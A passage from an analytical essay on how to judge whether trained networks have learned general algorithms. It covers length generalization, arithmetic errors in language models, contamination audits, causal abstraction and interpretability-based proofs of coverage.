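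No way of representing positions worked for every task. A network may therefore fail on longer inputs because it cannot locate the items in them, even if it combines those items correctly once it has located them. Similarly, the network with 113 input positions cannot receive the number 120. Under a test that counts all lengths, neither network would have a general algorithm, although the fault may be in how they receive their inputs.

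An evaluator could also reach different verdicts on the same model at different points in its training. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on texts longer than those in training peaked after roughly 12,000 to 28,000 steps under the usual settings and then declined. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, greatly reduced this decline.

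### Slips in long sums

Large language models are a harder case. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that newer ones have since replaced, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model added pairs of numbers of equal length, with 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except a version of Gemini that could run code, which still made some mistakes.

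Two kinds of error explained about 63% of GPT-5's wrong answers, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the first kind, the model misaligned the two numbers. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three. In the second, the model carried a 1 when a column added up to 9, or failed to carry when it added up to 10. These carrying errors looked like independent accidents. If one happens with probability p at each such column, a sum with n such columns comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n.

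When two numbers with random digits are added, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of error on each of these columns and makes no other errors. A ten-digit sum has about two such columns, so the system has a 98% chance of getting it right. A hundred-digit sum has about 19, and the chance falls to 83%. A system could therefore follow the school method at every length and still score lower on longer numbers, so a decline with length does not show that it lacks a general algorithm. The pattern of errors is more informative, because a procedure that had reached the end of its range would fail differently.

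Written reasoning also changes the results. When Altabaa and colleagues turned off reasoning, the language models they tested reliably solved only two tasks at all sizes up to 128. Both tasks were simple and involved checking for a single item. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the settings, though not binary addition.

### When agreement on short inputs is enough

If the domain includes every length, no finite test can cover it, but under some conditions a finite test can still show whether a network is right on all of it. In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) study transformers that calculate with a fixed set of numerical values and receive no information about positions. They prove that for any two such networks there is a length C such that, if the networks agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on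 strings of every length. C depends on the networks' sizes, the number of distinct symbols and the available numerical values.

The proof combines the two networks into a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and enters a special state if they ever disagree. The machine can stay in a state, but it can never return to one it has left, so any path to disagreement involves at most C moves between states. If the networks agree on every string of up to C symbols, they therefore agree on all longer strings too.

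For random training strings, Henry and colleagues bound the error on longer strings by

ρB / (N a), with a = Pr(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C).

N is the number of training strings, K their maximum length and s the number of symbols. B depends on the sizes of the networks and the desired confidence, and ρ = s/(s − 1). The quantity a is the chance of at least C successes in K tries when each try succeeds with probability 1/s.

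Suppose s = 2 and C = 10. With K = 10, a is 1 in 1,024, because all ten tries must succeed. With K = 20, it is about 0.59. Doubling the length of the strings therefore cuts the number needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 600. When K is below C, there is no guarantee.

If someone can write the target function as a network of this kind, the theorem replaces an infinite set of inputs with a finite one. But C can be enormous, since in the worst case it must grow at least in proportion to the number of distinct numerical values, and 16-bit numbers allow up to 65,536. These networks also cannot compute parity, which requires switching back and forth between "odd" and "even". For less restricted transformers, Henry and colleagues cite a proof that no general method can compute a length like C.

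### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Another way to find untrained inputs is to change the rules of a familiar task. In base ten, 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the units digit is 0 and 1 is carried. In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base ten but much less reliably in base nine. They took gaps like this as a sign that models rely partly on procedures specific to the usual version of a task.

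Later models have done much better. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested four GPT models on number problems in other bases, and the two most advanced, GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved all of them. Examples in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), which uses Wu and colleagues' prompt, suggest two ways a model can do this. To add 66 and 50 in base seven, it can divide each column total by seven and carry. It can also convert the numbers to base ten, giving 48 and 35, add them to get 83, and convert the sum back to 146. The second method uses ordinary addition, so a model can succeed in a new base without using a new way of adding.

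Results for smaller models are mixed. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B usually failed at base-seven addition. The experimenters then trained it on a single problem until it solved that problem consistently, and tested it on 128 new ones. Accuracy on the new problems peaked just as the model mastered the training problem. One example holds almost no information about other sums, so the model probably had most of the procedure already. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), scores fell on questions with contrary-to-fact rules, from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models fell back on the usual facts.

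A model's first answers can be a misleading guide to which problems it can solve. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on arithmetic problems in bases seven and ten, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ widely in how many problems they solved at least once. For example, suppose one model solves every problem half the time and another always solves the same half of the problems. Both would score about 50% on the first attempt, but after 32 attempts the first model would have solved practically all of them. Coverage sets are defined for procedures that give one definite answer to each input, but a model that samples its answers can give different answers to the same input.

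The main objection to this rule is that changing the base changes the target function. A child who has only learned to add in base ten has a general method for base ten, even if the child fails in base nine. The test makes sense if the base is part of the input, so that the domain contains triples such as (9, 27, 62). Success then supports a broader algorithm that adds in any base, but we can infer little from failure about the narrower base-ten algorithm.

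The rule also needs a definite right answer under the changed conditions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on open-ended questions about what would follow from an imagined change, and GPT-5.5 got the highest final score, 64.62. These questions have no single correct answer, so the score depends on the grading scheme as well as the models' ability to reason from a new premise.

### Unusual but legal states

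Games and street maps have rules that apply to every state, however rarely it occurs. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) used this to test transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and found valid routes between new pairs of places. But when the researchers replaced 1% of one model's turns with other legal turns, its share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. The map they reconstructed from its answers contained streets that do not exist.

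A model trained on random walks through the city handled detours far better than one trained on efficient routes. Its training data included many more of the states that detours produce, so it did better partly because the detours were closer to what it was trained on.

The 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, applied a different test to a transformer trained on planetary orbits. The model predicted the orbits accurately, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. This test is closer to Morrison's test of relearning than to a detour, because it examines what the model can reuse for a new task.

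Chess gives similar results. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models followed the rules less well as positions became less familiar, even though the rules are the same in every position. The decline appeared in three generations of GPT models and two other families, and persisted with added reasoning. Tests on more typical positions can fail to distinguish pattern matching from understanding. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model that can only do chess puzzles, outperformed recent open chess-trained language models on beginner-level puzzles. The paper attributes this to pattern matching rather than a deeper understanding of the game.

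This rule works well where someone has written down the legal states in advance, as Markov would have wanted, but it can still be too strict. If a taxi model always makes its own turns, it may never reach the states in which it fails, so its owner could reasonably leave them out of the domain, but a driver who has to depart from the model's route to avoid roadworks could not reasonably do so.

### Establishing that an input is untrained

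All these rules assume that the evaluator knows what was in the training data. This holds in experiments on modular addition, where the experimenter chooses which examples to train on. But a large language model trains on a substantial part of the internet, and outsiders usually cannot search its training data. That data may include benchmark questions or their answers, a problem known as *contamination*.

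An exact-match check looks for the test question word for word in the training set. A near-duplicate check also catches copies with small changes, usually by counting shared phrases. Neither catches a paraphrase, which keeps the content and changes the wording. Modular addition has something like a paraphrase too. If (100, 50) is in the training set, an exact-match check will classify (50, 100) as untrained, although a model that ignores the order of the numbers already has its answer.

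An audit's result depends greatly on its method. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) audited MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark in 57 subjects, using three methods and six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

The first check was a web search for 513 questions. It flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. A flag shows that the text was available online, but not that any model trained on it.

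Another 100 questions were tested in their original wording and in two rewritten versions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described the key subjects indirectly. The drop could mean that the models had memorized the original wording, but the rewritten questions may also have been harder or less clear. GPT-4o's accuracy, however, rose from 58.8% on the originals to 67.7% on the paraphrases.

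In their third method, they hid part of each of the 513 questions and asked the models to restore it. They flagged a question if a model recovered at least half the words of a hidden wrong answer, or the exact word missing from the question. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions. Reddy and Karmakar conclude that the models had memorized most of the benchmark, but the figure is probably too high, because someone who has never seen a question can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. They don't account for this when they compare the models' success at restoring missing words with picking words at random.

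The estimates of 13.8% and 72.5% are for the same questions, so an evaluator who relies on a single audit could get a very different count of untrained inputs depending on which audit they choose.

### Problems without a known answer

Problems that were still open when training ended avoid most of this difficulty, because the training data cannot contain an answer that nobody had found, even if it contains the question. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that the company removed three of them because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most in a single prompt each. According to a November 2026 post by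 the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

A stored answer cannot explain the solved problems, unless someone had already solved them in a place the experts overlooked. Like most proofs by people, these proofs may combine known methods, but finding the right combination is the hard part. The solutions are stronger evidence against a lookup table than any contamination audit can provide.

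It is less clear what general algorithm the model has. The 372 problems are about 9% of those it received, and nobody has defined the domain of mathematics problems that a general method should solve. Open problems are the clearest examples of untrained inputs, but they are a poor sample of that domain because people had already solved the easier ones.

### What would settle the choice

A right answer on an untrained input is good evidence for a general algorithm only if the most plausible alternative would get that input wrong. A random held-out pair is enough to detect a lookup table that has blanks for untrained inputs. Detecting a system that answers by similarity to stored examples takes inputs unlike those examples, and detecting a shortcut that works only on short strings takes longer ones. No single rule for choosing inputs is best for every task, so an evaluator should name the alternative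 first.

Researchers could compare the rules on procedures whose inner workings they already know. They could give the same task to Chatterjee's network of tables, a nearest-neighbor method, an adder with a limited carry and a correct adder, then check which rule separates the correct adder from the others with the fewest tests. Networks whose mechanisms researchers have worked out, such as the one Nanda and colleagues studied, would make the comparison more realistic. For some kinds of network, a theorem like that of Henry and colleagues could show how far the test has to go.

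Such a comparison works only if people already agree on which procedures are general. Most people would agree that neither a table with blanks nor an adder that ignores long carries is general. They would disagree about a complete table, which passes the test under any rule that counts only inputs within the table's domain.

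## Whether coverage is a property of the mechanism

Changing the test inputs changes a procedure's coverage score but not its coverage set. For a given target function and domain, the mechanism alone determines the coverage set of any network that has fixed weights and gives one definite answer to each input.

Two evaluators can therefore report different scores for the same procedure without contradicting each other. If they disagree about whether a particular input is in the coverage set, one of them is wrong, and running the procedure on that input will show which. They still have to choose a target function and a domain, but once they have, the procedure determines which inputs are covered, just as a bridge's strength determines whether it can carry a truck of a chosen weight.

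This settles the part of the dispute that concerns test distributions. It doesn't answer Block's argument, because different mechanisms can determine the same coverage set. A complete table for addition modulo 113, for example, has the same coverage set as the adding procedure. It also doesn't help an evaluator whose domain is too large to search, who has to predict most of the coverage set from something other than answers. The remaining questions are whether some fact about the mechanism, beyond its answers, makes it general, and whether anyone can establish that fact without making new choices.

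### Answers the system never gave

Philosophers of computation have faced a similar problem when explaining what makes a physical object run a program. One simple proposal is that the object runs a program if it passes through states that match the program's states. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that this condition is far too easy to satisfy. Someone could label a rock's state at noon "100 and 50" and its state a minute later "37", and under this proposal the rock would have added 100 and 50 modulo 113.

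David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labels must also match what would have happened under other conditions. If the rock had started in a state labeled "100 and 51", it would have had to end in one labeled "38", and nothing about the rock ensures that. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Chalmers also required the system to divide into parts whose causal relations mirror those among the components of the program's state.

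The complete table meets the first requirement, so the second one matters. The table would have returned the right answer for every pair, including 38 for (100, 51). Answers to what-if questions about inputs only restate the coverage set. The table and the adding procedure differ on what-if questions about their parts. Changing the adding procedure's running total from 150 to 151 would make it return 38 instead of 37, but the table has no running total to change.

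In *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin imagined a machine that reproduces one run of a program through a fixed series of simple movements. Other machines are attached to it and would take over if the input were different. They stay idle during the actual run, but without them the machine would not support the right counterfactuals, and so would not be running the program. Maudlin was arguing against the theory that running the right program makes a machine conscious. It is hard to believe that parts that do nothing could determine whether a machine is conscious.

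Suppose a similar device adds modulo 113 by storing the answer 37 for (100, 50) and sending every other pair to an adding circuit. Its coverage set is the whole domain. Cutting the wire to the adding circuit would reduce the coverage set to one pair, but the device would still handle (100, 50) as before.

This isn't very paradoxical for coverage, which belongs to the whole mechanism, including the parts that a given run doesn't use. A car with a spare tire is better prepared for a puncture even on trips when no puncture happens. But we can infer little from full coverage about how a system reached any particular answer, since this device looks up 37 and calculates everything else.

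### Testing the steps inside

Causal abstraction makes what-if questions about parts precise by mapping a network's states to an algorithm's variables so that interventions on both have matching effects. Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. The answer is yes for two squares and two circles, and for a square with a circle and a star with a moon, but no for two squares and a star with a moon.

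A small circuit can solve the task with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. The variable B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are equal, and B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are equal. The output C is 1 if B1 and B2 are equal.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the circuit run as usual. In an *interchange intervention*, that value is the one the variable has when the circuit runs on a different input. On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), both B1 and B2 are 1, so C is 1. On (1, 0, 0, 0), B1 is 0. Setting B1 to this 0 in the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) changes C to 0, although the first two inputs of that run are still equal.

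Geiger and colleagues also give a small neural network for the task. Its first layer contains the units

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1),

and two more that do the same for x3 and x4. The first two units are equal exactly when x1 and x2 are equal, so together they can stand for B1. On (1, 1, 0, 0) they hold the values 0 and 0, and on (1, 0, 0, 0) they hold 1 and 0. Copying 1 and 0 into the run on (1, 1, 0, 0) should change the network's answer from yes to no, as it did in the circuit.

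The general condition is

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. The condition must hold for every intervention that ω covers. In practice, researchers try many pairs of inputs and report the share of interventions after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

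In trained networks, groups of units seldom correspond so neatly to variables. When Geiger and other colleagues studied a network that had learned the same-or-different task, they could not find the circuit in any grouping of its units. They found it after rotating the space of a layer's possible values so that each variable corresponded to certain directions in it. The philosophical paper therefore defines implementation in two steps. First, a *translation* redescribes the network with new variables, without losing information. The algorithm must then be a causal abstraction of the redescribed network.

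The definition depends on which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step. A separate part records whether the first two inputs are equal, but nothing uses this record. A translation can define B1 as the record and B2 as whether the record agrees with the final answer. The second circuit then implements the original algorithm, even though setting B1 now means replacing the rule that produces the circuit's answer. The one-step part could even be a table of 16 stored answers, so if any translation is allowed, a complete table with one unused part counts as comparing the two pairs step by step.

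Geiger and colleagues accept this as implementation in a minimal sense, because someone could use the translation to control the circuit, but they deny that it is a good explanation. Researchers nearly always want to know what a system will do in cases they have not observed, or after more training, and few tasks have a complete list of inputs. Suppose a child succeeds with shapes and faces. If she does so by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down once she can tell them apart. The arrows only have to enter the procedure in the right place. An algorithm that exists only under a contrived translation does not support this kind of prediction.

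This is a good reason to care about implementation, but it makes the inner-process view depend partly on coverage. On this account, an implementation is genuine rather than contrived because it helps predict right answers on new inputs.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how much depends on the choice of mapping. If researchers may use any mapping, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

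- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite, as the possible strings of text do.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer to every input.

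The proof relies on the fact that no layer loses information about the input. A complicated enough mapping can therefore, in effect, carry out the algorithm itself. It can identify the input from a layer's state and compute the value each of the algorithm's variables should have. After an intervention, it can turn the altered state into one from which the rest of the network produces the required answer. The third condition guarantees that such a state exists.

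The fifth condition matters most here because it requires the network to have full coverage, so the theorem doesn't imply that a network that fails at addition can add. It shows that unrestricted causal abstraction finds no differences among networks that meet all the conditions. A network that stored every sum modulo 113 and one that used rotations would both implement every algorithm for addition that fits inside them. Without limits on the mapping, the test of inner process therefore gives the same result as the coverage criterion.

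In experiments that went beyond the theorem, Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesized algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. With a flexible mapping, models with random weights matched the algorithm in 100% of interventions, although they could not do the task. A random model contains no algorithm for picking the right name, so the fitted mapping must have supplied it.

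One reply is that the mapping should pass a coverage test too, so that a claim about a mechanism has to hold on inputs that played no part in finding the mapping. The 100% figure came from new sentences that used familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, much as a procedure can handle new draws from its training distribution but nothing further away.

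Another reply is to allow only simple mappings. Rotations and other linear mappings cannot do much calculation. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, these mappings came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained. But some networks store information in ways that no linear mapping can separate, so this restriction could miss a real algorithm. Sutter and colleagues admit they cannot formally justify their inclination to trust the linear results.

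Linear mappings are also less safe than they looked. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Parasite Features* that a linear mapping can join two unrelated parts of a network. Suppose one unit is −2 when the subject of a sentence is a man and 2 when it is a woman, but nothing in the network uses it. Another unit makes the verb singular at −1 and plural at 1. A linear mapping can treat the diagonal between these two units as a single variable.

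To copy this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the researcher takes the difference between the two states, (4, 0), and keeps only the part along the diagonal, (2, 2). Adding this to the man's state raises the verb unit from −1 to 1, so "is" becomes "are". The network never chooses the verb's number by the subject's gender, but this result makes it look as if it does.

The 2026 experiments found such features in pretrained models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition. *Parasite Features* concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network, even when the mappings are linear. A match is therefore only evidence that the account is faithful, and Shieber gives behavior the same status as evidence.

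An evaluator who looks inside a network still has to decide which inputs matter. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. They define the second kind of match over "some data distribution D", so an explanation can be faithful to the steps a network takes on short sums and wrong about its steps on long ones.

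### Reading coverage from the weights

The best case for inspection is one in which the algorithm, once found, implies the coverage set. Nanda and colleagues' analysis of modular addition comes close. The rotations they found consist of sines and cosines at a few frequencies. The network combines these so that the score for each candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum, over the frequencies k it uses, of

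cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each cosine is at most 1. It equals 1 only when k(a + b − c) is a multiple of 113, and since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this happens only when c is the right answer. The right answer therefore gets the highest score for every pair. This argument doesn't depend on which pairs were in the training set, so it covers the untrained pairs even if none of them are tested.

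A real network only approximates the formula, so the size of the margin between the right answer and the next-best answer matters. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the next-best scores 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015. Adding k = 10 with equal weight raises the margin to about 0.15, which is presumably why networks use several frequencies. If every score is off by less than half the margin, every answer is right.

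Knowing the coverage set would not have revealed this method. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that networks trained on the same kind of task can learn a different way of combining the sines and cosines, depending on their design and training settings.

Turning such an analysis into a guarantee requires bounding the approximation errors over the whole domain. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues attempted this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Running a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this soon takes a lot of computation, since four numbers with 64 possible values each make 16,777,216 inputs.

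A shorter proof can use the mechanism. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most attention. If a proof shows that the largest number gets the most attention even in the least favorable combination, it covers all the other combinations too. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds.

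The main obstacle was noise. A network contains many small leftover effects with no apparent pattern, and a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the wrong direction. A hundred effects of up to 0.01 each could add up to 1 in the worst case, even if in practice they mostly cancel out and their sum rarely exceeds about 0.1. The proved accuracy can therefore be far below the real accuracy.

A follow-up paper, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), studied networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. The paper reports that its explanation of the networks led to a proof that ran about three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The researchers could not get a useful guarantee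 from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, which suggests that those explanations left out something important.

These proofs are the clearest examples of establishing coverage by examining a mechanism. A proved bound holds for the whole domain, so it doesn't depend on which inputs someone chose to test. But the networks are tiny, and for most of them a computer could have tried every input. Nobody has yet proved a comparable bound for a large language model.

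### The averaged table

Inspection can also make a network look more general than it is. Janati and colleagues showed this with their table of 3,830 training pairs, which gets less than 1% of the 8,939 held-out pairs right. After they passed its outputs through a filter that researchers use to look for the addition algorithm, it got all the held-out pairs right.

The filter starts from a Fourier transform, which breaks a network's outputs or internal states into waves over the grid of 12,769 pairs. It keeps only the waves that depend on a + b, together with the overall average. If a network does nearly as well with only these waves as it does normally, that seems to show that it relies on them. But Janati and colleagues prove that keeping all of these waves is exactly the same as averaging over pairs with the same sum:

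filtered output for (a, b) = (1/113) × the sum of the outputs for (a + t, b − t), for t from 0 to 112,

with all numbers taken modulo 113.

For the held-out pair (100, 50), the table gives every candidate a score of zero. The filter averages these scores with the table's scores for (101, 49), (99, 51) and the other pairs whose sum is 37. About 34 of these 113 pairs are in the training set, and for each of them the table gives 37 a score of one and every other candidate zero. The average is therefore about 0.3 for 37 and zero for the rest, so the filtered table's answer is 37. The same happens for any sum with at least one training pair. With a random 30% of the pairs in the training set, the chance that at least one sum has no training pair is less than 3 in 10^16.

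The generality comes from the filter. It has to group the pairs by their sums modulo 113 to determine which outputs to average, and that grouping is the target function. The table contributes only one stored example for each group.

Stricter versions of the test did not remove the problem. Janati and colleagues built a second table that adjusts each score for the number of training pairs with that sum. It reached 100% held-out accuracy when the filter kept only the overall average and any one of the 56 frequencies. When the filter instead removed the addition waves, held-out accuracy fell to 0% for both tables, which could look like further evidence that they had relied on an addition algorithm.

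Filtering affects claims about when an algorithm forms. In one run, a transformer scored 95.14% over the full grid after filtering, while its accuracy on held-out pairs without the filter was 0.30%. The filter could have produced the high score from memorized answers, so the score doesn't show that the network had already learned to add. Nanda and colleagues used a similar filter to argue that the algorithm in their network formed gradually, before held-out accuracy rose.

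They also removed the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs, which increased as the algorithm formed. Removing the addition waves from Janati and colleagues' tables leaves every training answer correct. This test on the training pairs therefore distinguishes the algorithm from a table, which a high filtered score does not.

A fairer way to look for hidden information is to fit a new readout, the final step that turns internal states into answers, using only the training examples. Fitting it this way uses no information about which held-out pairs share a sum. Janati and colleagues found that such a readout got at most 1.12% of held-out pairs right while a network was still memorizing, and at least 99.40% once the network had generalized.

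The same method recovered high accuracy in networks that had generalized and then collapsed. In one of them, a single update reduced held-out accuracy from 99.99% to 0.93%, and restoring only the old readout raised it to 100%. In five collapsed networks, newly fitted readouts got between 98.20% and 100% of the held-out pairs right. Most of what the networks needed for addition had survived, but their coverage sets had shrunk. Whether the mechanism is still general therefore depends on whether the readout counts as part of it. For predicting answers it has to count, since the answers come from the whole network.

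### Predicting answers to new inputs

If generality is a fact about the mechanism, inspecting a network on familiar inputs should help predict its answers to unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that had to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules gave the same answers on the training data. One accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones, and the other also requires the brackets to be properly nested. Only the first rule accepts strings such as `)(`.

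All the models scored at least 99% on new strings of the familiar kind, but they followed different rules on strings where the rules disagree. Li and colleagues examined attention, which controls how much a network draws on each position in its input. In some models, part of the attention mechanism picked out positions where the closing brackets so far outnumbered the opening ones. These models usually applied the nesting rule to the strings that separate the rules. Inspecting attention on familiar inputs therefore predicted part of the coverage set that an ordinary held-out test could not reveal.

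However, the parts that predicted the nesting rule did not always produce it. When Li and colleagues disabled them, some turned out to have been working against the rule. The presence of these parts reliably indicated nesting in this population of models, but it might not do so in models with a different design or different training.

A few models judged the new strings by their first bracket alone. This rule would have misclassified half of the training strings they had to reject, so they can't have relied on it for the training data. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, it resembles the idle parts of Maudlin's machine, since it had no visible effect on familiar inputs but determined the answers to others.

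In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model's individual answers would be right. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two amounts. They first located the internal states that carry the key steps on familiar prices in dollars, then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with the lira sign.

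For each new question, they copied the relevant internal state into the model's runs on familiar questions. If those runs then produced the model's answer to the new question, they predicted that this answer was right. The idea is that if the model has properly worked out whether the price is in range, the result should also work in other contexts. The method can be used without knowing the right answer to the new question.

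Huang and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. On the changed inputs, their best method improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84%. This is the most direct evidence that causal analysis helps predict a coverage set, because it concerns particular inputs. But the method works only for tasks in which researchers have already found the steps, and it locates those steps with linear mappings, which can pick up parasite features.

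Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compared whole models instead. They studied 48 image classifiers that had to recognize the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. For each kind of object and each style, they extracted the circuit, the small part of the network that contributes most to recognizing it. Their score is

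average similarity of circuits for the same object − average similarity of circuits for different objects,

where each comparison is across styles. If the circuits for dogs in two styles have a similarity of 0.9, those for horses 0.8, and the two comparisons between dogs and horses 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60.

The score ranked the models in nearly the same order as their accuracy on a style left out of training, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Measures that compare internal activity instead of circuits reached at most 0.58. A better baseline is ordinary accuracy on the familiar styles, which reached 0.73 without looking inside the models. The circuit score therefore added information, though less than the comparison with other internal measures suggests. On two larger sets of images, the figures were 0.82 against 0.68 and 0.79 against 0.62.

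Banerjee and colleagues prove that with enough sampled styles, their estimates rank the models in the same order as the true circuit scores. They assume that this order predicts accuracy, which they tested on their models but did not prove. Their method does not identify which images a model will get wrong. It supports the claim that generality has a basis in the mechanism, but measures that basis only well enough to rank models.

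### Experiments that could decide

A more decisive experiment would compare inspecting a network's weights with testing its answers. One group could train networks on tasks with a known target function and give some of them hidden limits, such as a rare pattern of digits that triggers wrong answers. A second group would get the weights and a fixed number of test results, and a third would get only the test results. Both would then try to name inputs that each network gets wrong. If the group with the weights consistently found failures that the other group missed, that would be good evidence that mechanisms contain usable information about coverage beyond what answers provide.

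The second group would also have to run its methods on a network with random weights and on a table of the training examples. If a method finds a general algorithm in either, the algorithm came from the method. When a method fits a mapping, the group should test that mapping on inputs unlike those used to fit it, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names.

Testing for wrong answers cannot distinguish a complete table from an adding procedure inside the table's domain, because neither gives any. They would differ if someone altered an intermediate step or, as Morrison proposed, retrained them on a related task. Evaluators who expect to do either have a practical reason to examine the mechanism. If they only want right answers from a fixed system on a fixed domain, they have no such reason, and the remaining disagreement for them is about how to use the word "algorithm".

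## How partial coverage should be graded

Full coverage is rare outside small domains such as addition modulo 113. Most trained networks, and many hand-written programs, are right on some untrained inputs and wrong on others. An evaluator can grade such a procedure in at least four ways, and the choice may change which of two procedures ranks higher.

| Grade | What it records | Judgment it serves |
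|---|---|---|
| Share correct | The coverage score under a stated test distribution | How often someone with similar inputs will get a right answer |
| Worst case | Whether any input in the domain gets a wrong answer | Whether the procedure is safe if an opponent picks the inputs |
| Separate dimensions | How far correctness extends in size, precision and so on | Whether the procedure will suit a new use |
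| Pattern of errors | Which inputs go wrong, and what the procedure returns for them | What the procedure computes, and whether someone can repair it |

The share of answers that are correct is the easiest grade to measure, but it can be very high even when the worst case is bad, as with the adder that misses long carries.

### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a procedure is wrong on a share e of the domain, and an evaluator tests N inputs, drawing each one evenly and independently. The chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − e)^N. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for e gives

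e ≈ ln(20) / N ≈ 3 / N.

After a million tests without a mistake, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3 in a million. If the error rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no mistakes would have been less than 5%.

There are 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, so an error bound of 3 in a million still allows 3 × 10^14 wrong answers. An adder that looks for carries in only the nearest six places gets about 1.8 × 10^14 pairs wrong, and it has about one chance in six of passing a million random tests. To bring the bound below a single wrong pair, the evaluator would need about 3 × 10^20 random tests, which is more than it would take to try every pair once.

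Random sampling can therefore support a grade based on the share of inputs answered correctly, but on a large domain it cannot support a worst-case grade. A worst-case grade requires a proof, either from a program's text, as with Euclid's method, or from a network's weights, as in the accuracy proofs for small transformers.

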